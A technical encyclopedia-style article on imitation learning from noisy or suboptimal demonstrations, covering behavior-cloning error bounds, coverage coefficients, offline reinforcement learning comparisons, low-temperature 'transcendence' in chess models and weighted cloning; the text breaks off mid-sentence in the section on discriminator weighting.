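# Imitation learning from noisy or suboptimal demonstrations, and whether learned rewards can exceed the demonstrator

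## Imitation learning and imperfect demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone or something else performing it. The recordings might show a person steering a robot arm, a driver at the wheel or an older program playing a video game. Engineers use it when showing good behavior is easier than writing a rule to score it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

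Most papers call the person or program that provides the demonstrations the expert, but "demonstrator" is more careful because that person or program may be mediocre. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write that an imitation learning agent is not generally meant to outperform the expert, and they treat methods that try to do so as exceptions. In one of the best-known attempts, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) reported agents that clearly outscored their demonstrators on simulated robots and Atari games.

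### States, actions and returns

In a simple example, a robot starts on an open floor divided into squares, with a goal eight squares to its right. At each time step, the robot moves one square in any of four directions or stays where it is, and receives a reward of −1. An episode, or one attempt at the task, ends when the robot reaches the goal.

The robot's current square is the state, and its possible moves are the actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; a deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given state. The reward is −1 per step, and the return is the total reward over the episode. The highest possible return is −8, which a robot gets by walking straight to the goal. Some policies never reach the goal, so designers limit the episode to a maximum number of steps, called the horizon. With a horizon of 100 steps, a robot that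 never moves has a return of −100.

Researchers call this bundle of states, actions, rewards and rules of movement a Markov decision process. It has one more ingredient, the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward lying t steps in the future by γ^t. The expected return of a policy π is then

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E is the average over everything random. With γ = 0.9 the straight walk costs about 5.7 instead of 8, because the later steps weigh less. A low γ makes an agent shortsighted. Learning algorithms commonly discount during training, but "return" without further qualification means the plain, undiscounted total.

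An imitation learner sees only what the demonstrator did, not the −1 rewards. Only the people who evaluate the result have access to the true reward.

### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

Behavior cloning, the simplest method, fits a policy by supervised learning, treating the demonstrator's action in each recorded state as the correct answer. *SynIL* (2026) gives the standard loss, the average of −log π(a|s) over all recorded pairs of state s and action a. For continuous actions such as motor torques, squared error is often used instead. The loss gives every pair the same weight, whether the action was good or bad. Suppose the demonstrator visited a square 100 times, moving right 80 times and standing still 20 times. The policy with the lowest loss moves right there with probability 0.8, so it stands still as often as the demonstrator did. This is the intuition behind the formal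 limits on cloning. A small error can also carry the robot into a state that no recording covers, where its next action is a guess, and the errors compound. *Physical AI* warns that a low imitation error on the recordings therefore does not guarantee success once the policy is running.

Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, expressed as a reward function under which the recorded behavior makes sense. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, then trains a policy on that learned reward. The policy can outperform the demonstrator because the reward can also score routes the demonstrator never took. If the learner correctly infers "reach the goal quickly" from a clumsy walk, it can go on to find a faster route. However, a set of recordings always fits many rewards. Brown and colleagues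 point to the degenerate case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which explains any behavior because every policy is optimal under it. They also warn of a subtler failure, in which the learned reward fits the demonstrator's bad habits, so that maximizing it reproduces them.

Methods also differ in whether the learner can act while it learns. An offline learner has only a fixed dataset, while an online learner can also try actions in the environment or a simulator, still without seeing the true reward. Behavior cloning is naturally offline. Inverse reinforcement learning typically needs a lot of online interaction, as *Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching* (2025) notes, because the agent has to try out policies to improve them. But it can also be done offline. Of the five methods that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis catalogue under inverse reinforcement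 learning, four must improve the policy using recorded transitions alone. Some interactive methods instead ask the demonstrator for the right action in states the learner has reached. This makes the learner's job much easier, but the learner is then no longer working from recordings alone.

### How demonstrations go wrong

Demonstrations are suboptimal whenever their return is below the best achievable. The cause matters because a remedy for one cause can be useless against another.

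Some mistakes are random slips in otherwise good behavior, such as a hand twitching or a player pressing a key late. Researchers call demonstrations with these mistakes noisy. The noise has the useful property that it varies, so a demonstrator who slips once in a given state mostly acts correctly in that state at other times.

A consistent bad habit has no such variation. If a driver brakes too early in every recording, a thousand more recordings would show the same habit, and a learner could not tell from the data alone that it is a mistake.

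Datasets also mix skill levels. For instance, the Medium-Expert locomotion data in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (2025) combine expert demonstrations with suboptimal ones. "The demonstrator" is then several demonstrators, and their average return may not match that of any one of them. A learner that could tell the good recordings from the bad would beat that average by copying only the good ones. That would be an achievement, but a much smaller one than finding behavior that nobody demonstrated.

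Some flaws in demonstrations come from the equipment. Brown and colleagues observe that some people perform a task well but struggle to guide a robot's limbs by hand or steer it remotely, while others lack the precision, timing or physical ability. A clumsy interface can produce jitter, which looks like random slips. It can also produce consistent errors that look like a habit. For example, a joystick that cannot command diagonal moves will put a corner in every recorded path. The learner may have an advantage over the demonstrator here because it drives the motors directly, but a learner trained purely by behavioral cloning will still copy the corner. Errors can also enter the record when the performance itself was flawless. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis mention incorrect action labels from careless annotators or faulty automatic labeling.

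Too little data is a separate problem from flawed demonstrations, but the two are easy to confuse because both lower the learner's return. Three perfect walks along the same row of squares don't show what to do one row higher, and a cloned robot that strays there may wander until the episode ends. More recordings from the same demonstrator would fix this if they covered the missing squares. So when a new method beats behavior cloning on a handful of good demonstrations, it may have made up for missing data without overcoming any flaw in the demonstrator.

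### Two demonstrators with the same return

The robot on the floor of squares can show why the kind of flaw matters. Give it two demonstrators.

Demonstrator A takes the shortest route, but at each step it stays put with probability 0.2, so it needs 8/0.8 = 10 steps on average to arrive. Demonstrator B never stays put, but it always takes a 10-step detour, stepping up one row, walking eight squares to the right and stepping back down. Both have an expected return of −10, while the optimum is −8.

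Return alone does not distinguish A from B, but their recordings are very different. In every square A passes through, the best action is also the most common, taken about four times in five. B's recordings show the robot moving up from the starting square every time and never show the direct route.

It also matters that A itself causes the hesitation. If the floor were sticky and held any robot in place one time in five, −10 would be the best achievable return and A would be optimal. The tie between A and B also depends on leaving the reward undiscounted. With γ = 0.9, their expected returns are about −6.47 and −6.51, a gap caused entirely by how discounting treats A's variable arrival times.

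Brown and colleagues define two ways a learned policy can outperform its demonstrations. It exceeds the demonstrator if its expected return under the true reward is higher than the average return of the demonstrations, and it exceeds the best demonstration if its expected return is higher than that demonstration's return. Comparing the demonstrations with the optimal return shows how much improvement was possible.

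| | Demonstrator A | Demonstrator B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | −10 | −10 |
| Best single demonstration, from ten | usually −8 | −10 |
| Optimum | −8 | −8 |

In the middle row, A completes a perfect walk with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so ten recordings of A include at least one perfect walk about 84% of the time. When they do, no learner can exceed the best demonstration, because −8 is the highest possible return. A learner with an expected return of −9 then beats both demonstrators' averages and B's best recording, but not A's. The stricter test of beating the best demonstration therefore gets harder as a noisy demonstrator supplies more recordings, while for a perfectly consistent demonstrator it is the same as beating the average.

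A's step count has a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the mean of only five recordings will typically differ from −10 by about 0.7. That is large when the gap between the demonstrator and the optimum is only 2, so a fair statistical comparison has to account for this error.

### The locomotion and navigation tasks

Most of the published evidence comes from a few simulated tasks. The four locomotion tasks come from Gymnasium, a library of test environments, and run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In each, a robot applies torques to its joints and earns reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for large torques.

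Hopper is a single leg with a torso on top and three powered joints. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, its reward at each step is its forward speed in meters per second, plus a bonus of 1 if the robot is "healthy", which in practice means upright. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds, so a Hopper that merely balanced in place for the full episode would score about 1,000, over a quarter of the page's reward threshold of 3,800. Walker2d has two legs and the same kind of bonus. Ant has four legs and eight joints, with an additional penalty for hard contact forces. HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, has no bonus for staying healthy, unlike the other three, and its episodes always run to the end.

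In the navigation tasks, the robot must reach a goal. In Maze2d, the agent uses two forces to push a point mass through a maze. *Guided Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2023) describes the usual reward as 1 for every step within 0.5 of the goal and 0 elsewhere. If the episode continues after arrival, a faster robot spends more steps at the goal and earns more, as *CHD* (2025) points out, but if arrival ends the episode, fast and slow trips both score 1. The Farama Foundation's *Point Maze*, the current version of the task, has a setting for whether the episode ends on arrival. In Ant-goal, the four-legged robot replaces the point mass and must reach a target position. In the closely related AntReach task of *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, the target appears at a random place on a perimeter.

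| Task | What the robot must do | What ends an episode early |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Hop forward fast | Torso below 0.7, or tilted more than 0.2 radians |
| Walker2d | Walk forward fast | Torso height outside 0.8–2.0, or tilt beyond 1 radian |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward fast | Nothing |
| Ant | Walk forward fast on four legs | Torso height outside 0.2–1.0 |
| Maze2d | Reach a goal in a maze | Arrival, in some versions |
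| Ant-goal | Reach a target on four legs | Depends on the study's version |

Gymnasium calls these early endings termination and distinguishes them from truncation, where an episode reaches its time limit. The difference can matter in imitation learning because an early ending gives the learner information about success or failure that it is not supposed to have. *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) therefore used fixed-length episodes in all but one of its tasks.

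The demonstrators in these studies are mostly programs, often ones that researchers trained on the same reward they later hide from the learner. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *FM-IRL*, trained theirs by reinforcement learning. To test the effect of demonstration quality, they used five sets of Walker2d demonstrations with average returns from 265 to 5,357. Nobody knows the optimum for Walker2d, so researchers have to use a strong program's score in its place, and 5,357 is only a lower bound. *FM-IRL* measures performance by return in Hopper and Walker2d but by success rate in Maze2d and Ant-goal. Success rate gives a learner no credit for reaching the goal sooner than its demonstrator.

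A planner and a controller generated the widely used Maze2d dataset by steering the point mass to one random goal after another, in what the Farama Foundation describes as one continuous trajectory. If a study then tests its learner on a single fixed goal, the recordings have a low return for that goal because the demonstrator was mostly heading to other goals, not because it lacked skill.

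## How the demonstrator's performance limits offline imitation

Given enough recordings, behavior cloning reproduces the demonstrator, mistakes included, and earns about the same return. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes how close the two returns are. It considers whole trajectories, meaning the full sequence of states and actions in each episode. Any policy assigns a probability to each possible trajectory, and cloning with the logarithmic loss amounts to choosing, from a set of candidate policies, the one that makes the recorded trajectories most probable.

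### From trajectories to returns

Let p(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ under the demonstrator and q(τ) its probability under the learner. The squared Hellinger distance between them is

D² = Σ (√p(τ) − √q(τ))²,

summed over all trajectories. Some textbooks put a factor of ½ in front. Foster and colleagues do not, so D² runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no trajectory in common. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, cloning achieves

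D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

Here n is the number of recorded trajectories, Π is the set of candidate policies, |Π| is the number of policies in that set, δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky sample, and log is the natural logarithm. The demonstrator's policy has to be in Π. A neural network can represent infinitely many policies, so for neural networks a measure of the network's complexity replaces log |Π|.

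A small distance between trajectories means a small difference in return. Suppose the best and worst possible returns differ by R. Then

|J(demonstrator) − J(learner)| ≤ R · ½ Σ |p(τ) − q(τ)| ≤ R · D ≤ R √(2 log(|Π|/δ)/n).

The first step holds because shifting probability from one trajectory to another changes the return by at most R. The second step follows from writing |p − q| as |√p − √q| · (√p + √q) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since the squares of √p + √q sum to at most 4.

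For the robot on the floor of squares, returns range from −100 to −8, so R = 92. If there are a million candidate policies and δ = 0.01, log(|Π|/δ) is about 18.4. With 10,000 recordings, D² is at most 0.0037 and D at most 0.061, so the learner's expected return is within 5.6 of the demonstrator's. With a million recordings, it is within 0.56.

The limit applies to how far the cloned policy can perform above the demonstrator as well as below. Demonstrator A, who hesitates one time in five, averages −10, while the optimum is −8. Beyond about 78,000 recordings, the permitted gap is less than 2, so with 99% probability the cloned policy falls short of the optimum. Foster and colleagues do not assume an optimal demonstrator, so more data brings the learner to the demonstrator's level even when that level is suboptimal.

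A demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state is easier to copy. Such a demonstrator gives zero probability to any trajectory containing a different action, so all the probability the learner gives to deviations counts toward D². The shortfall in return is then at most 4R times D² rather than R times D, and Foster and colleagues derive a limit of 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n. For demonstrator B, which takes the detour, this limit is 1.4 steps with 10,000 recordings. Lowering it to a tenth of a step takes about 140,000 recordings, compared with 31 million under the general formula. Both figures are worst-case guarantees and are very pessimistic here, because a single recording of B on this floor shows the action for every square on its path, and a learner that copies it scores exactly −10.

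The ceiling on the learner's performance depends on the demonstrator's policy being among those the learner can choose. A learner restricted to deterministic policies cannot reproduce the demonstrator's hesitation and may average it out.

### Compounding errors

Older analyses of cloning gave weaker guarantees for long tasks. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short version of the argument, which goes back to Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell in 2010. Suppose a task lasts H steps, with a reward of up to 1 per step. The learner picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step and earns nothing after its first mistake. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and forfeits the reward from the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Summing over t gives an expected loss of at most about εH².

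With ε = 0.001, the learner loses about 4.9 of 100 points on a 100-step task and about 18.8 of 200 on a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If the learner lost only one point per mistake, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Whether this quadratic growth is inevitable depends on what the learner has to learn. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can do better than a shortfall proportional to |S|H²/N, where |S| is the number of states and N the number of recorded trajectories. That holds even if the learner can ask the demonstrator for advice along the way. But their setting allows a separate rule for every time step, so a longer task also means more rules to learn. Foster and colleagues point out that practical systems nearly always use one network for all steps. For a deterministic demonstrator, their limit on the shortfall then grows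 much more slowly:

| Rewards | One policy shared by all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total return stays in a fixed range | No growth with H | Grows as H |
| Up to 1 per step | Grows as H | Grows as H² |

The quadratic dependence on task length partly reappears when the demonstrator acts randomly. With rewards of up to 1 per step, a task twice as long can then need four times as many recordings for the same shortfall, and Foster and colleagues show that this is unavoidable in general. The increase is smaller if no single action can change the return by much.

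They also tested the prediction by training cloned policies on episodes of 50 to 500 steps, with rewards rescaled so that the demonstrator always averaged about 1. In Walker2d, the shortfall hardly changed with episode length. In the Atari game BeamRider, it shrank slightly, perhaps because longer episodes contain more examples. It grew in a task where a language model had to close brackets in the right order, but longer sequences in that task also require a more complex policy.

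The success on Walker2d is slightly surprising, because its actions are continuous and the Hellinger guarantee is fragile for continuous actions. If a demonstrator always applies a torque of exactly 0.3 and the learner applies 0.3001, they have no trajectory in common, and D² takes its maximum value of 2. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this is more than a technicality by constructing tasks in which the learner's error grows exponentially with H, although the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and the system settles down by itself after a disturbance. The construction uses a pair of systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the recordings. A learner that imitates well enough on the recorded states will destabilize one of the two.

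This result covers every method that learns from the demonstrations alone and outputs a simple, smooth policy, including offline reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction. It does not cover policies that commit to several actions at once, policies with more complicated randomness (such as diffusion models), or recordings sufficiently spread out around the demonstrator's path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies the first and third of these exceptions as remedies.

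Action chunking, in which a policy commits to several actions at once, is now standard in robotics. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, measured its effect on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 successful human demonstrations each. A policy that chose one action at a time from the current camera image succeeded in 68.9% of attempts. Action chunking raised the success rate to 89.2% on the same demonstrations. A policy that chose one action at a time, but from an image several steps old, reached 94.0%.

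Stale information helps for two reasons. The learner has drifted less at the time of the earlier image, so that image looks more like the training data. People also pause at certain moments, such as when they grip a drawer handle, and a single current image does not show how long the pause has lasted. On a harder set of tasks, old images alone were not enough. In one task that involves hanging up a tool, success rose from 28.0% to 51.6% with a delay and to 75.2% with chunks. Every Libero recording ends in success, so even the 94% policy was regaining performance that cloning had lost and had not surpassed its demonstrators.

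### The coverage coefficient

So far, the learned policy has been compared with the demonstrator. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, instead measure how far it falls short of the optimal policy, which requires a number describing how well the data cover optimal behavior.

The number is the coverage coefficient C\*. Let d\*(s,a) be the share of its time that an optimal policy spends taking action a in state s, and μ(s,a) the share of the dataset with that same pair. C\* is the smallest number for which

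d\*(s,a) ≤ C\* · μ(s,a) for every state and action.

If an optimal policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 5% of the data, C\* is at least 2. The formal definition discounts the shares so that later steps count for less, but plain step counts are enough for the robot. An optimal robot moves right once from each of the eight squares on the direct route, so each move makes up an eighth of its steps. Demonstrator A takes ten steps on average, so each of those moves makes up a tenth of its data, and C\* = (1/8)/(1/10) = 1.25. C\* is infinite for demonstrator B because B never moves right from the starting square.

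Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, used C\* to put datasets on a single scale. At C\* = 1 the data come from an optimal policy, and higher values mean that other behavior is mixed in. In problems with only one decision, if C\* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half the data. Choosing the most common action then finds the best one, with a chance of error that falls exponentially as data accumulate.

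Kumar and colleagues' limit for cloning is

shortfall from the optimum ≲ (C\* − 1)H/2 + |S|Hι/N.

N is now the number of individual recorded steps, ι stands for logarithmic factors, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". H is the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so γ = 0.99 gives H = 100. Kumar and colleagues assume that no trajectory's return exceeds 1, which suits tasks that an agent either completes or fails.

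Only the second term, which accounts for having too little data, shrinks as N grows. With H = 100 and C\* = 1.01, the first term equals 0.01 × 100/2 = 0.5, half of the maximum return, however many recordings the learner has. At C\* = 1.02 it reaches 1, the maximum return, so the bound rules nothing out.

The 0.5 comes from an upper bound, so cloning need not do that badly. The proof splits the shortfall into the gap between the optimal policy and the demonstrator and the gap between the demonstrator and the learner. The term (C\* − 1)H/2 is a loose bound on the first gap, and a much tighter one is often available. Suppose the data are complete episodes from one policy, with the same starting states as the test and no negative rewards. By the definition of C\*, the demonstrator spends at least 1/C\* as much time on every state-action pair as the optimal policy does, so it collects at least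 1/C\* of the optimal return. With C\* = 1.01 that is 99%, so the demonstrator's shortfall is at most about 0.01.

The part that does not shrink is the demonstrator's own shortfall. Foster and colleagues' two-sided limit is the better evidence for it because it shows that a learner able to represent the demonstrator's policy will end up with the demonstrator's return, not just that it might.

### What changes when the learner sees rewards

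Offline reinforcement learning also works from a fixed dataset, but each recorded step comes with its reward. Kumar and colleagues analyze a conservative version, which subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward of actions that are rare in the data, so that the learner does not chase lucky flukes. Its shortfall from the optimum is

≲ √(C\*|S|Hι/N) + C\*|S|Hι/N.

Here C\* only multiplies terms that shrink with N. Poor coverage slows learning, but with enough data the learner approaches the optimum even if the demonstrator was far from it. A learner that sees A's rewards can learn that standing still loses a point and gains nothing.

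An imitation learner never sees those rewards, so the comparison does not show a flaw in cloning as an imitation method. Even with rewards, the guarantee requires a finite C\*, so it gives no useful bound for demonstrator B. And if the demonstrator is optimal, Kumar and colleagues prove that no offline method can improve on cloning's worst case by more than logarithmic factors, because the remaining errors come from states missing from the recorded data.

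Their experiments used conservative Q-learning (CQL), a practical method of this kind. In the maze tasks a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal. In the manipulation tasks a robot arm had to complete sequences such as opening a drawer and grasping an object. Scripts served as the demonstrators, and the noisy data included failed attempts by noisier scripts. The figures are success rates:

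| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 53.2% | 20.8% | 55.9% | – |
| Medium maze, varied starts | 55.2% | 19.0% | 67.0% | – |
| Large maze | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Large maze, varied starts | 1.3% | 0.0% | 5.1% | – |
| Open-grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close-open-grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
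| Pick-place-open-grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

On expert data, offline reinforcement learning did well only after careful tuning, which Kumar and colleagues did without extra trials in the environment. Without tuning, it did worse than behavioral cloning in six of the seven table rows. The maze results are largely inconclusive because they come from three seeds and most of the differences are within the reported error. In manipulation, the tuned method clearly outperformed cloning, even though cloning was scored at its best point in training.

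In the last column, CQL trained on noisy data beat cloning trained on an equal amount of expert data by 59 to 73 percentage points. A learner that uses rewards can learn from recorded failures because they are marked as earning nothing, while a cloned policy would copy them. However, the tables do not give the scripts' own success rates, so the experiments do not establish that either learner exceeded its demonstrator.

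*Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) found a similar pattern in data pooled from different robots. On expert recordings of forward movement, cloning scored 63.31 and implicit Q-learning, another offline method, scored 63.39. On replay data containing many suboptimal trajectories, cloning scored 49.71 and implicit Q-learning scored 54.61, a gap much larger than the variation across five seeds.

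Some offline methods reintroduce the limit set by the demonstrator's performance. A popular way to keep a policy from trying actions absent from the data is to add a cloning term to its training objective, which pulls the policy toward the recorded actions. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this term can hold the policy back when the recorded actions are poor, even after the learner's value estimates favor better ones.

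### When acting in the environment helps

Unlike an offline learner, an imitation learner that can act in its environment can observe where its actions lead. If the demonstrator is still available, the learner can also query it for the action to take in the states it reaches.

Knowing where actions lead helps a learner even without further advice. Rajaraman and colleagues studied a learner that knows exactly how actions change the environment's state but has only recordings of a deterministic demonstrator. Their method copies the demonstrator in every recorded state and elsewhere chooses actions that keep its overall behavior close to the demonstrator's. The upper bound on its shortfall grows as H^1.5 instead of H², where H is the number of steps in the task. For a 100-step task, this makes the bound ten times smaller, ignoring constants.

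Foster and colleagues prove that if the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy and uses one policy for all steps, asking the demonstrator for advice cannot improve on the worst-case guarantee for cloning. This applies even to DAgger, the best-known method that asks for advice, whose success is usually attributed to the learner practicing how to recover from its own mistakes. DAgger adds the demonstrator's answers to the dataset and retrains the learner.

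In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation: advice helps when the demonstrator's policy is too complicated for the learner to represent. The learner may still be able to represent the demonstrator's value function, which can be much simpler. This function gives the expected return from taking an action in a state and following the demonstrator's policy afterward. If two routes around an obstacle are equally long, the value is the same for both, but a learner copying the policy has to reproduce whatever odd rule the demonstrator used to choose between them.

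The OVI method learns one time step at a time, starting with the first. The learner runs its current policy and asks the demonstrator for an action in each state it reaches. It then looks for the candidate value function under which the demonstrator's choices beat its own by the most, shifts probability toward actions with high values under this function, and repeats. The number of queries it needs depends on the number of candidate value functions, not on the complexity of the demonstrator's policy.

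Without advice, the simpler target is not enough. Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions, one of them correct, in which any offline learner still needs a number of recordings proportional to the number of states. They also give an example in which offline methods that derive their policy only from such value functions fall short by at least a quarter of a point, even with unlimited data. The recordings do not show which of several apparently equal actions leads somewhere the demonstrator never went. Even with advice, knowing the reward of each step is not enough, because the learner still does not know how to reach the rewarding states.

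The experiments used four Gymnasium environments, with networks 64 units wide as demonstrators. The learners had networks between 2 and 64 units wide and received either 10 recorded trajectories or 10 rounds of advice. Results were averaged over 50 seeds. Cloning and DAgger both did well at full width but deteriorated as the learner's network shrank, while OVI performed well even at the smallest size. DAgger had the same access to advice as OVI, so advice alone does not explain the difference.

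In another synthetic task, OVI's return approached the demonstrator's while its trajectories stayed as different from the demonstrator's as before. A learner can therefore match the demonstrator's return without matching its behavior, and a learner that matches only the return is not subject to the two-sided limit on cloning. OVI could earn a higher return than the demonstrator, but it guarantees only that its return will be at most a chosen amount lower.

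## Doing better offline by averaging out mistakes and weighting data

An offline learner can avoid copying all of the demonstrator's mistakes by averaging, which means choosing the most common action in each state, or by weighting the data so that some recorded steps count more than others.

### Taking the most likely action

A policy cloned from demonstrator A, the hesitant robot, moves right four times in five and averages −10. If the robot instead always takes the cloned policy's most probable action, it moves right every time and scores −8, the optimum. The same rule doesn't improve a policy cloned from demonstrator B, which still scores −10 because B's most likely route is the detour.

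Sampling at a temperature τ gives a gradual version of this rule. It raises each action's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and sampling at a temperature near 0 almost always picks the most likely action. For A, τ = 0.5 raises the probability of moving right from 0.8 to 0.94 and the average return to −8.5. At τ = 0.25, the average return is about −8.03.

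In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when low temperatures let a learner outperform its demonstrators. They define "transcendence" as achieving a higher expected reward than the best demonstrator in the data. With several demonstrators, this is harder than beating their joint average but usually easier than beating the best single demonstration.

The theory treats each decision separately and assumes unlimited data. If every demonstrator is equally likely to have handled any given input, a learner that samples actions at the probabilities it learned earns the average of the demonstrators' rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them. To beat the best demonstrator, the learner has to change those probabilities, which it can do by sampling at a low temperature.

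Their Proposition 3 covers a single noisy demonstrator who acts optimally with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks an action at random. With k actions, one of them best, the probabilities are

- best action: 1 − ρ + ρ/k
- each other action: ρ/k.

The best action is always more probable than any other by 1 − ρ, so at a low enough temperature the learner beats the demonstrator, however large ρ is, as long as it is below 1. For example, if the robot's demonstrator picks at random among the five possible actions 90% of the time, the best action has a probability of 28% and each of the others 18%. The demonstrator's most common action is therefore still the best one, even though the demonstrator is wrong 72% of the time.

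With limited data, the most common recorded action can be the wrong one. In ten recordings of A, there is a just under 0.5% chance that standing still outnumbers moving right in at least one of the eight squares. A robot that always takes the most common action would then stop in that square for the rest of the episode and score −100. A low temperature makes this rare mistake permanent, whereas the original policy would have moved on after a step or two.

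Continuous actions such as torques need a different kind of average, because recorded values rarely match exactly. Cloning with squared error learns the mean of the recorded actions in similar states. If the recorded torques scatter evenly around the right one, their mean is the right torque. But if half the demonstrations steer left around a pillar and half steer right, following the mean action leads to a collision with the pillar.

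### A test on chess games

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory by training transformers, the type of network behind language models, on human chess games from a collection of about a billion on the website Lichess. They trained each network to predict the next character of the written game record, using only games between players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. They did not give the networks the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

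Zhang and colleagues rated each network by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. They had measured the engine's ratings in games against programs that imitate human players of known strength. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, so they outperformed every player in their training data. The network with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap. At the original temperature, no network exceeded its cap.

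The improvement came from a small share of positions. Stockfish's estimate of the 1000-cap network's chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, from 37.8% to just under 40%, but in some positions it rose by more than 5 points. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This pattern fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different positions.

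Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500-cap network failed because stronger players make less varied mistakes. In their account, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, but the same is not true of 1500- and 2000-rated players. Players' moves in common positions did become less varied as the cap rose, but this compares only three datasets, so it is suggestive at best. They also caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

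### What averaging needs

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of improvement "skill denoising" and gives three conditions for it: the demonstrators' errors are uncorrelated, the demonstrators all face the same range of inputs, and the test inputs come from within that range.

They tested the first condition with simulated experts who wrote sentences about fictional people and places. Each expert knew a fixed fraction of the facts and had a random false belief about each of the others. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on 10 million of the experts' paragraphs. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly when it always chose its most likely answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%. The true answer was usually the most likely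 one because the experts' false beliefs were scattered over many alternatives.

If the experts had shared the same false beliefs, the vote would have confirmed them. Demonstrator B's detour is an error of this kind.

Averaging out mistakes works only on familiar inputs, and this condition is hard to meet. Few chess positions beyond about the fifteenth move occur twice, so the chess networks could not simply tally the moves players chose in each position and had to treat similar positions alike. A robot that has drifted off the recorded path has the same problem, because there are no actions to average in a state that no demonstrator visited.

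Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways to outperform every source. In skill selection, each demonstrator supplies more data about what it does well. Suppose one driver knows the north of a maze, another knows the south, and each records mostly in the area they know. A learner trained on both can cross the whole maze better than either driver. For two demonstrators, they prove that outperforming both requires a positive link, averaged over the test inputs, between how much better one demonstrator is on an input and how much more of the data on that input it supplies. In skill generalization, the model combines facts from different experts to answer questions that none of them could. The inputs no longer have to be familiar, and success depends on how well the network generalizes.

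### Weighting the cloning loss

Skill selection depends on the demonstrators' own choice of what to record. Weighting lets the designer make a similar choice afterward. It multiplies each step's contribution to the cloning loss by a weight f(s,a), so the learner minimizes the average of

−f(s,a) · log π(a|s).

With enough data and a flexible policy, the probability of each action in a state becomes proportional to the action's share of the recordings in that state multiplied by its weight. Halving the weight on A's pauses raises the average return from −10 to −9, and a weight of zero raises it to −8. No weights can help with B, because B's recordings never include moving right from the starting square, and weighting cannot add a missing action.

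An early method by Sasaki and Yamashina (2021) needs only the recordings. It clones the data, then weights each step by the probability the cloned policy gives its action. If the cloned policy gives an action probability p, the reweighted policy's probability is proportional to p², the same as sampling the cloned policy at a temperature of 0.5. A second round of reweighting makes it proportional to p³. This is averaging again, done during training, and it fails where the most common action is wrong.

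Other methods get their weights from people. An annotator can give demonstrations a confidence score for how good they are, or pick out a small set of good recordings to compare with the rest. DWBC, the method in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022), uses the second approach, with a small set G of good recordings and a large mixed set M. A discriminator gives each step a score d between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles G.

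An ordinary classifier would learn to give a score near 0 to everything in M, including the good steps. DWBC therefore treats M as unlabeled and trains the discriminator to minimize

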